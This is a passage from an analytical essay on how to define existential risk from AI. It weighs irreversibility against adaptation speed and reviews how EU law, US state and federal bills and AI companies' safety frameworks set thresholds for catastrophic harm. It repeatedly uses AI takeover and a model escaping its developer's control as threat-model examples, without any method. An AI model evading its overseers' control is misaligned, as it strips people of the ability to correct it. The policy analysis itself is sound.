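A chatbot with 100 million users is not necessarily far above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

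They then tested the idea with 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model. An "authority", played by the same model, read everyone's opinions on a political or social question from Reddit and announced a combined view. The simulated people consulted it and revised their opinions, round after round. On all four questions, the group moved close to one end of the range of opinion. On one question, opinions began in two camps with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

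This shows that the loop can produce agreement, at least among language models told to treat the authority as an expert. But the simulation introduced no new evidence that might have changed beliefs, so it does not show lock-in. Qiu and colleagues list adding such evidence as future work.

The data on real people come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. If chatbots narrow people's ideas, the range of concepts in users' messages should shrink over time. For moral, political and religious concepts, the range shrank in conversations with GPT-4 but grew in those with GPT-3.5. The evidence that model updates affected diversity was stronger. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, as one would expect if each version had learned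 from more recent human opinions.

When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures again pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might have been better at some popular task. Even if chatbots do narrow the range of what people write about, that range can widen again. The study gives some reason to monitor chatbots' influence, but no evidence that people had lost the ability to revise a belief.

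### How permanent a loss has to be

No test could establish that a loss will last forever, so a usable test of irreversibility has to allow for degrees. Consider a case in Greaves's formula where a free future is worth 100, a locked-in one is worth 5, and an existential catastrophe requires a loss of 50. A takeover then counts as an existential catastrophe only if the chance of recovery is below about 47%.

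That calculation treats recovery as something that happens either immediately or never. In practice, a regime might fall in any year. Suppose that it has the same chance $h$ of falling each year, that humanity would otherwise have $T$ years of free future, and that freedom returns in full when the regime falls. The expected share of the future that people spend under the regime is then approximately

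$$\frac{1-e^{-hT}}{hT}$$

Multiplying this share by 95, the difference in value between the two futures, gives the expected loss. For a future of a million years, the results are as follows:

| Chance that the regime falls each year | Average time until it falls, if the future had no end | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 9.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million years | 60 |
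| 1 in 10,000,000 | 10 million years | 90 |

The loss exceeds 50 only if the yearly chance of collapse is below about 1.5 in a million. No regime in history has been that durable, so the argument of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman matters a great deal. A regime that AI made last ten times as long as an ordinary dictatorship would be horrifying for those who lived under it, but would still fall far short of the threshold.

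The result also depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If only 100 years remained, the regime with a 1 in 100 chance of falling each year would have an expected loss of 60 and would count as an existential catastrophe. Two people who agree about how stable a regime is can therefore disagree about whether its victory is existential if one of them expects humanity to have a much longer future.

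### What it is worth to wait

Irreversibility also matters before anyone knows whether a change will be harmful, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974. In Sunstein's retelling of Arrow and Fisher's example, officials who do not yet know how the costs and benefits compare must decide whether to preserve an ancient redwood forest or let loggers clear it. They can change their minds later if they preserve the forest, but not if they let it be cleared. Arrow and Fisher concluded that officials should subtract the value of the lost option, which economists call the option value of waiting, from the expected benefits of clearing.

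Suppose that a new AI system will bring either a gain of 10 or a loss of 8, each with a 50% chance:

- If a government deploys it now and can never withdraw it, the expected result is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 8 = 1$.
- If the government first pays 1 to find out which it will be, and deploys the system only if it is beneficial, the expected result is $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$.
- If the government deploys it now but can withdraw a bad system early, for a total loss of 1, the expected result is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.5$.

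Deploying the system irreversibly would be worthwhile on average, with an expected value of 1, but waiting to learn more is better, with an expected value of 4. If the government can withdraw the system cheaply, it should deploy now, because deployment is then worth up to 4.5. How much it should spend to keep that ability, for instance by continuing to employ people who can do the work without AI, depends on what it would do otherwise. The ability to withdraw is worth up to 3.5 if the government would otherwise deploy irreversibly, but only up to 0.5 if it would otherwise wait and learn.

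The government doesn't have to be unusually cautious for this to hold, since the calculation uses only averages. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, likewise distinguish the effect from risk aversion. The effect comes from the chance to learn something before making a commitment.

The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on how much one expects to learn. If a trial of the AI system gave the right answer only 90% of the time, waiting would be worth 3.1 instead of 4. If it were right only two thirds of the time, waiting would be worth 1, the same as deploying immediately. If people can discover the harms of AI only by using it, as in one version of Gans's model, a government that keeps the system in a laboratory may lose the benefits of earlier use and learn nothing.

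The decision is more complicated when a government can deploy a little of a technology instead of all or none. Earlier economists concluded that irreversibility often does not justify a smaller first step in such cases. Narain and colleagues argue that it justifies one in many more cases, and that the known exceptions are unusual. On their definition, the more people expect to learn, the closer their first choice should be to the one that leaves the most options open. If hospitals could never remove an AI system after installing it, health officials should start with fewer hospitals when results from a large trial are due soon than when no trial is planned.

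Waiting can have irreversible effects too. Sunstein observes that efforts to slow climate change require unrecoverable investments, and may lead countries to build nuclear power stations with irreversible risks of their own. He concludes that "we are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." Similarly, if an AI system could discover a treatment for a fatal disease, the patients who died during a two-year delay would be a permanent loss. Waiting may also fail to keep the option open, because a rival company or country may deploy the system anyway. Option value is therefore a good argument for delay only after one has compared what waiting and deploying would each make impossible.

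### Four objections to irreversibility

Sunstein's most basic objection is that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time moves only forward. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot get the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how one describes it. A government can demolish a road it built in May, but it cannot go back and use the land for something else that month. The month-long failure of a widely used AI model would be irreversible in the same way, since nobody could recover the month or bring back the people who died in it.

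Sunstein answers that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean large, lasting changes for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but preventing it doesn't require a special principle. On this reading, irreversibility matters mainly because it makes serious harms worse. The disputed definition needs some minimum size for the harm, but sets none.

Sunstein also describes a second reading, on which a loss is irreversible because nothing else is the same kind of thing as what was lost. Someone who mourns an extinct species does not think any amount of money would make up for it. He later adds, in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), that some losses are irreparable because nothing anyone can do about them is enough.

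This reading complicates the idea that a civilisation can recover. Suppose a collapse destroyed every existing culture, and 2,000 years later the survivors' descendants had built an equally free and prosperous society. On the standard view, humanity would have recovered most of what it lost. Someone who valued the lost cultures themselves could reply that the loss was total. Deciding whether a harm is reversible can therefore require deciding what was valuable.

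Another objection is that some irreversible changes are good. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and almost everyone hopes it never comes back. A permanent end to slavery would also be a form of lock-in, as would a lasting worldwide agreement never to build mirror bacteria. The word "harm" in the definition excludes these cases, but people may later regret a choice that seemed obviously good when they locked it in.

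Irreversibility is hard to use as a practical test because people can rarely observe permanence in time to act. Even 500 years without a successful revolution would not show that a dictatorship is permanent, because a later revolution could still succeed. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, only the regime's inner circle knows that nobody can overthrow it, while everyone else goes on hoping. A regulator who waited for proof that harm from AI was irreversible would be too late to prevent it. People can partly solve this problem by estimating the chance of recovery before the harm occurs, but such estimates are often little more than guesses.

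The last objection is that a harm can be temporary and still be as bad as extinction. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, in the 21st century, creates more people than one would expect to live after 2200 and has all of them tortured throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 the world is back to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as in extinction.

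Greaves suggests that a definition might exclude this case, because it is unrealistic and the disasters people worry about would lower the value of the whole future. She notes that "permanent" has two readings here. Counting from the 2020s, the sadist has permanently destroyed much of the value of humanity's future, since nothing later can make up for the suffering. But the future that remains in 2200 is as good as ever. To exclude the case, a definition must require that the loss persist whatever date one counts from.

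The case would be harder to set aside if people could create large numbers of digital minds capable of suffering. But even without new kinds of minds, a nuclear war that killed billions would be just as terrible even if the survivors' descendants eventually recovered. Irreversibility identifies the disasters that leave no chance to try again, but it doesn't measure everything that makes a disaster bad.

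### What adaptation speed can detect

People can measure adaptation speed while a change is under way, so they do not have to wait to find out whether the harm is permanent. Suppose AI systems cause 100 new security problems a month and engineers can solve 90. The backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year. Governments can see that the engineers are falling behind and respond by hiring more of them or slowing deployment.

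But the backlog does not measure how much is at stake. The figures would be the same whether the unsolved problems were spelling mistakes or flaws in the controls of nuclear power stations. Fast changes can also be harmless or welcome. If a cheap new medicine cured most cancers within a year, pension funds, hospitals and insurers would struggle to keep up, but few people would call the result a catastrophe.

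Some fast changes are very harmful without threatening civilisation. COVID-19, for example, overwhelmed health services around the world. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) puts the death toll at between 6 and 20 million, a tiny fraction of the losses usually associated with a global catastrophe. The pandemic exposed a serious weakness in societies' ability to respond. The speed of adaptation in early 2020 was a good reason to raise the alarm, but not to conclude that civilisation was about to end.

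Testing for adaptation speed can also miss real harm, which is the more dangerous mistake. The slow transfer of decisions to AI need not produce any backlog, and smooth adjustment can even cause the harm. A university that stops training translators because nobody hires them is adapting well to AI, but it also leaves fewer people who could take over if the AI failed. In Qiu and colleagues' model of beliefs, too, things seem to users to be going well, because they agree with each other more and feel surer that they are right.

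What adaptation speed leaves out is how long people have before a change becomes irreversible. Let $T_R$ be the time they need to notice a harm, agree on a remedy and carry it out, and let $T_N$ be the time until reversal is no longer possible at an acceptable cost. They lose the chance to reverse it if

$$T_R > T_N$$

Suppose health officials need two years to find a dangerous flaw in a diagnostic system and replace the system. If enough doctors can still work without it for the next ten years, the officials will be in time, even if the system reached every hospital in a month. They will be too late if those doctors retire within 18 months and nobody replaces them. A rapid change is dangerous when it shortens the time left to reverse it ($T_N$), and slow institutions are dangerous because they lengthen the time needed to remedy it ($T_R$). But $T_R$ can also be long because nobody sees a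 problem, in which case even a very slow change can become permanent.

### The two tests side by side

The four test cases, along with Greaves's imaginary sadist, show how often the tests disagree:

| Case | Is the harm irreversible? | Does the change outrun adaptation? |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt takeover | Yes, if people cannot regain control | Yes, though perhaps too fast for a warning to help |
| Slow transfer | Yes, if people lose the power or the will to reverse it | Not necessarily |
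| Worldwide dictatorship | It depends on the chance of escape | Perhaps during the takeover, but not once the regime is stable |
| Month-long failure | Not for civilisation, if the economy recovers | Yes |
| Short-lived suffering on an astronomical scale | Not for the future after 2200 | Yes, since nobody stops it in time |

The tests agree most clearly about the abrupt takeover, where an alarm may come too late to help. For the month-long failure, adaptation speed is a useful warning of serious harm, but treating it as a sign of existential catastrophe would overstate the harm. The worldwide dictatorship shows why the timing of a measurement matters. A regime that has crushed all opposition may be very stable, and its institutions may cope well with every new technology because they no longer have to persuade anyone.

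Irreversibility is therefore the better definition of existential harm, as long as the definition also states how large the loss must be and requires only a probability, not certainty, that the loss is permanent. The slow transfer and the dictatorship would be existential because people could not recover most of what they had lost, whether they lost it quickly or slowly. If we used "existential catastrophe" for a society that fell badly behind for ten years and then caught up, we would have no separate term for one that never caught up.

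Adaptation speed works better as a warning. Stauffer and colleagues include both ideas among ten characteristics of hazards that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes. One is an irreversible shift in social and economic systems, and another is the ability to bypass established means of response and recovery. Listing them separately makes sense because a hazard can have either without the other.

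If "adequate governance" means institutions that can notice and correct harm in time, the disputed definition already gives irreversibility and adaptation speed different roles. Irreversibility determines what counts as the disaster, and adaptation speed helps explain how a society gets there. This division is sensible, but a government that watched only for institutions falling behind would miss the slow transfer.

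To detect irreversible harm, the government would also have to monitor whether people could still go back to working without AI. A hospital could work without its AI systems for one day a year and record how many patients it treated. If that number fell every year while the hospital's normal results improved, the staff would be adapting well to AI while losing the ability to work without it. Such a drill would measure the staff's skill and how much care would be lost without AI. It would reveal much less about power, because a hospital might be able to work without AI in a country where nobody was allowed to order it to.

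## How laws and AI companies draw the line

Irreversibility plays only a small part in the rules that now govern advanced AI, though it may be the better definition of existential harm. A court could hardly determine whether a company had destroyed half the expected value of the future. Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly chosen criteria they can check, such as how much computing power a developer used or how many people one incident could kill.

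The main exception is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, whose tests are human extinction and worldwide setbacks to civilisation. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require a single incident, so damage that accumulates over decades could qualify. This vague wording causes few problems because the act only requires officials to assess risks and plan for them, and does not penalise companies for misjudging whether something would set civilisation back.

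### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if they pose a "systemic risk". The definition begins with capability. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies and customers that use the models.

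Reach can therefore make an impact significant, but it can't replace capability. Suppose 200 million Europeans used an ordinary chatbot that made them slightly more hostile to immigrants. The effect on society might be large, but almost any chatbot could cause it. On a literal reading, the risk would not be systemic, because it would not be specific to the most advanced models.

An annex to the act gives reach more weight. It lists seven criteria that the European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider when deciding whether a model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Most concern the model itself, such as its size and test results, but one is the number of registered end-users. Another is impact on the EU market, which the EU presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Meeting this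 criterion does not automatically bring a model under the rules. But because the annex refers to "capabilities or an impact", the Commission can apparently include a popular model of middling ability, even though the definition of systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities. The proposal by Röttger and colleagues for measuring reach would make the user criteria easier to apply, but would not resolve this apparent conflict between the annex and the definition.

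In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the act. Its European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes down on the side of capability. An appendix treats high-impact capability as an essential characteristic of systemic risk. It then lists characteristics that only contribute:

- the risk grows with the model's reach;
- harm can arrive faster than people can respond;
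- one risk can set off others;
- the result is difficult or impossible to reverse.

These four characteristics correspond closely to the scale claim, the adaptation view, the accumulation view and the irreversibility test. But a harm could have all four and still fall outside the definition if a mediocre model could cause it. The independent experts who led the drafting intended the rules to be narrow. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules, and urged the Commission to apply them only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

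This creates a problem as AI improves, because the most advanced models keep changing. Suppose only the most advanced model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and three years later a hundred cheaper models can do the same. More people could misuse the ability, but it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The definition fits the beginning of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer much better than the end.

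The AI Act also regulates deployment through its rules for "high-risk" systems. These rules depend on what a system is used for, such as running critical infrastructure or helping judges, not on whether its abilities are exceptional. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for such uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys that already have their own safety laws. It left the definition of systemic risk, the annex and the computing threshold unchanged. The high-risk rules come closer than any other part of European law to the disputed definition's concern with ungoverned deployment, but they mainly govern systems one at a time, so many systems could each comply and together still leave a country unable to manage without AI.

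### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

A developer can't test a model's capabilities before building it, but can calculate how much computing the training will take. Under the AI Act, the European Union presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Laws in California and New York use a threshold ten times higher, $10^{26}$, and include the computing used for later changes to the model.

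A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the European threshold after about 17 trillion tokens and the American one after about 170 trillion.

These thresholds measure the scale of training. They don't measure how a model is used, and they are an imperfect guide to capability. The experts who led the drafting of the European code warned that a threshold that once covered a handful of models could soon cover hundreds. They suggested raising it, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or adding measures of capability. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

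A threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If an ability first appears in a model trained with $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and the amount needed halves every year, a developer could reproduce it three years later with $5 \times 10^{25}$, half the American threshold. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further laws.

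The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would make this problem harder to fix. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the $10^{26}$ threshold but not lower it. The official would have to consider improvements in efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering models with the same abilities.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

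In SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
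- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same test, and adds that a fall in share value is not property damage. The governor signed this version in March 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

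Both states first considered a higher threshold. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier draft of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 deaths, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier New York text that covered 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. The difference between 50 and 100 deaths does not affect whether a civilisation survives. The figures mark the incidents that legislators wanted companies to prepare for.

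These incidents are tiny by the standards of existential risk research. Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, about 800 million people, is 16 million times the 50 deaths used in the American state laws. The state laws still cover larger disasters, because an engineered virus that could kill billions could also kill more than 50 people. Their low threshold includes harms of a wide range of sizes, but their other conditions limit the kinds of harm that count.

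The most important condition is the single incident. Let $d_i$ be the number of people killed or seriously injured in incident $i$. The laws require the first of these conditions, whereas a test of accumulated harm would use the second:

$$\max_i d_i > 50 \qquad\qquad \sum_i d_i > 50$$

The same applies to money. Suppose criminals use AI agents to extort \$10,000 from each of a million people. The total is \$10 billion, ten times the legal threshold, but no single extortion comes near that threshold. A prosecutor might persuade a court to treat the whole campaign as one incident. That would be much harder if hundreds of unconnected gangs were responsible, though the victims would have lost just as much.

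The list of three behaviours excludes even more. Of the four imagined test cases, the state definitions clearly cover only one:

- The abrupt takeover counts, since the AI system escapes its developer's control.
- The slow transfer does not, because there is no incident and each decision to rely on AI is voluntary.
- The worldwide dictatorship may not, because the machines are under their ruler's control. Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so a regime that first rewrote federal law might be exempt.
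- The month-long failure could kill far more than 50 people at once, but a model that merely stops working has not helped to make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped.

An AI failure like the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 could cause billions of dollars of damage and still not be a "catastrophic" incident under California law. This last case is the most surprising, because a single-incident test seems designed for sudden disasters with countable damage.

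Both states' laws cover models that have no customers. Under these laws, a catastrophic risk can arise from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and large developers must regularly send officials a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These rules make sense if a capable model can do harm from inside a laboratory, as the discoveries about encryption suggest, and not only through wide deployment.

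### Imminent danger in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan lists as pending in committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026), keeps the single-incident requirement and both figures. It adds cyber weapons to the list. The states require expert-level help with weapons, but the Act requires only that the model's assistance is "not publicly available". The bill would also make developers report more near misses. In California and New York, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts as a "critical safety incident" on its own only if someone dies or is injured. Under the federal bill it would count even if nobody was hurt, so officials could learn of a weakness before it caused harm.

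The bill also defines how much safety is enough. Developers would have to reduce the risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing \$1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of \$10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were \$20 billion. The definition does not mention whether the damage is reversible. One assessor could treat irreversible harm as larger, but another could weigh a trillion dollars of flooded warehouses the same as a trillion dollars of damage that ended a country's ability to govern itself.

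According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", without specifying a number of days.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which the news outlet Politico obtained and published in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than \$1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Press accounts of the draft do not mention a requirement that the harm come from a single incident,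 but requiring the risk to be imminent would exclude much of the same slow harm.

The draft would also make the government prove its case in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that judges would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised changes after complaints like this.

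One can reasonably argue for requiring imminence, because a government that could ban any model that might contribute to some distant social harm could ban almost any model it disliked. But it can become too late to prevent a harm before the harm is imminent. If hospitals will be unable to work without a particular model in five years, and training enough staff to avoid this takes six, the harm is not imminent but it is already too late to prevent it. Even when a danger is sudden, the government needs time to prepare a case and a court needs time to hear it. If that takes three weeks and a company will release the model in two, the order will come after the release.

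### What AI companies count as severe harm

AI companies set their own thresholds for harm before governments did, and usually set them much higher. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition covered only harm that an AI model caused directly and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

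The last condition would exclude most accumulated harm. Suppose ten companies' chatbots together destroy public trust in elections, and any nine would have been enough. Removing any one company would not have prevented the disaster, so by this test none of them caused it. SB 53 is more flexible, because it is enough for a developer to "materially contribute" to the harm.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the framework, OpenAI closely tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to remedy it. In principle, a slow harm could therefore qualify if nobody could undo it. But a gradual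 loss of human influence would be difficult to measure, and it was not among the categories OpenAI tracked, which were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assesses models against "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One level concerns models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories earlier that year. The companies thus disagreed about how to treat a harm that depends more than most on how many people use a model.

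The state laws have made the companies' own figures less important. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the requirements "would formalize practices" that the company and other developers already followed. But the law sets its own, much lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, and large developers must plan for catastrophes that meet it, whatever figure they would have chosen. The law lets each company decide which capabilities would make such a catastrophe possible.

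Companies are also trying to influence the next laws. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews provision by provision. That month, Anthropic asked Congress to address biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026). All four concern what a model can do, and the last is also a reason to expect AI to change faster than society can adapt.

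### The definitions compared

In the table, a dash means that the factor is not part of the definition.

| Definition | Size of harm | Capability | Deployment scale | Speed | Reversibility | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statute of 2022 | Extinction, or a worldwide setback to civilisation | – | – | – | Only in that extinction is permanent | Can count |
| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | Can make the impact significant | – | – | Can count, if specific to advanced models |
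| EU code of practice | As in the AI Act | Essential | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes | Cascades contribute |
| California and New York | Over 50 people or \$1 billion | Three listed behaviours | – | – | – | Excluded: single incident |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 50 people or \$1 billion | Three listed behaviours | – | Imminence, for emergency powers | – | Excluded: single incident |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Over 50 people or \$1 billion | Three listed sources | – | Imminence, to block a model | – | Mostly excluded by imminence |
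| Anthropic, 2023 | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | The model must cause the harm directly | – | – | – | Mostly excluded by direct causation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tracked capabilities | – | Enough if instantaneous | Enough if irremediable | Possible, but must be measurable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe" harm | Critical capability levels | – | – | – | – |

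Except for the 2022 statute, every definition depends on what a model can do or has done. Only the two European texts mention deployment scale. The disputed definition, which treats wide deployment rather than capability as the cause, therefore has almost no counterpart in the rules for advanced AI. This is evidence of what legislators and companies fear, and perhaps of what they find convenient to regulate, but it doesn't show that they are right.

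### Why lawmakers count deaths and dollars

A company that faces a penalty needs to know in advance what the law requires. In New York, a large developer can be fined up to \$1 million for a first violation and up to \$3 million for later ones. When California's officials review which models and developers SB 53 should cover, they must aim for simple definitions that people can apply early and that allow outside verification. The required review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state may update its computing threshold while the list of harms stays the same.

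Measuring harm in deaths and dollars also avoids arguments about values. Cremer and Kemp object that "humanity's potential" means different things to different people, but legislators who disagree about what makes a good civilisation can still agree on whether more than 50 people died. Responsibility is also easier to trace for a single incident than for the decline of a profession or a newspaper industry.

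Even with SB 53's numerical thresholds for harm, a company still has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable" and "material", and the law does not attach a probability to either word. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths might seem material to one company and remote to another.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but it is unclear what counts as one. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The act's definition includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Under a literal reading, a month-long power failure that engineers eventually repaired would not meet this criterion, though it would still be a serious incident if it caused deaths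 or serious damage to property. Irreversibility is a sensible test of existential harm, but it suits incident reporting poorly because reports are useful mainly while people can still fix the problem.

Users are easy to count, so a preference for countable thresholds also doesn't explain why American lawmakers left out deployment scale. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball has drafted a statute with a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year, and the EU has a threshold of 10,000 business users. A legislature concerned mainly with reach could write a definition at least as precise as one based on computing power.

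In their findings for SB 53, California's legislators were concerned with advanced systems whose capabilities could lead to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and with the need to avoid burdening smaller companies. One statute doesn't have to cover every harm, and consumer protection, employment and discrimination laws deal with more ordinary ones. But those laws mostly deal with particular wrongs to particular people, so they may not cover a loss that results from many lawful decisions. CalMatters (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't apply to systems that governments use to profile or score people, which can lead officials to deny them services or accuse them of fraud. A person who is wrongly accused may have a legal remedy, but none of these American laws defines catastrophe in a way that would include citizens gradually losing the ability to challenge such systems.

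The statistics will have the same gap. California must publish an annual report summarizing critical safety incidents from 2027, and New York from 2028. These reports could show whether serious incidents are becoming more common. But they will include only events that qualify individually, so they would omit a thousand smaller failures in hospitals, banks and public offices, even if those failures together did more damage than any incident in the reports.

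## Should a definition of existential risk name its cause?

California's law on advanced AI names both a harm and its sources, because a company that has to prevent a harm needs to know what could cause it. The disputed definition likewise names both harm to civilisation and its cause, which is wide deployment without adequate governance. "Existential risk from AI" would therefore not cover a disaster with another cause.

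Greaves points out that anyone can narrow a definition based on value by adding descriptive conditions that pick out the cases they consider important. For example, they could require that the loss be irreversible, or that it come from inadequately managed new technology. The narrower definition makes it clearer what to look for, but it is more complex and covers fewer cases. How much it leaves out depends on what one believes about the world. The technology condition excludes little for someone who thinks badly managed technology is nearly the whole danger, but a great deal for someone who fears asteroids.

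She justifies adding permanence to the definition on the grounds that the cases it excludes are unrealistic. Adding "ungoverned scale" is harder to justify this way, because it could exclude an abrupt takeover, one of the catastrophes researchers fear most.

The phrase "existential risk from AI" names a cause, and nobody objects to that. Police forces likewise count deaths from drunk driving separately from other road deaths. But it would be a mistake to define a road death as a death caused by a drunk driver, and then conclude that drink causes every road death.

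### The case for naming ungoverned scale

One advantage of the definition is that it directs attention to institutions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the economic, political and material conditions that AI depends on, such as investment, chips and the ownership of data centres. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow. The reviewers want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcomes and more to how AI fits into society. Their search terms included "rogue AI", which favoured papers about machines escaping control, and they searched in September 2024, before the main paper on gradual disempowerment appeared. Even so, researchers would find governance harder to ignore if they had to mention it to call something an existential risk.

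The definition also links present harms to extreme ones. Officials who investigate faulty hospital software would be doing an early part of the same job as officials who try to prevent a collapse. This link may also help campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is evidence about what persuades people, but a persuasive description of a danger can still be wrong about its cause.

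A third attraction of the definition is that it doesn't require predicting whether or when superintelligence will arrive. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write in the *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that superintelligence is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for AI to cause real harm. But their claim is about real harm, which need not be existential. They think manipulation by AI could damage democracy and the social fabric, and add that such risks "may not be existential, but they are certainly bad enough". They would probably reject the definition's terminology, though they share its priorities.

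Most of these advantages don't require changing what "existential risk" means. *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks* lists the rapid scale of deployment as one of five conditions that together make AI more likely to harm society. Readers can accept or reject this causal claim without first agreeing on a definition.

### What the wording settles in advance

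Let $X$ be an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and let $U$ mean that ungoverned deployment brought it about. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } U) + P(X \text{ and not } U)$$

How much of the existential risk from AI comes from ungoverned deployment is an empirical question. The disputed definition excludes risk from any other cause, so ungoverned deployment accounts for 100% of the total regardless of the evidence.

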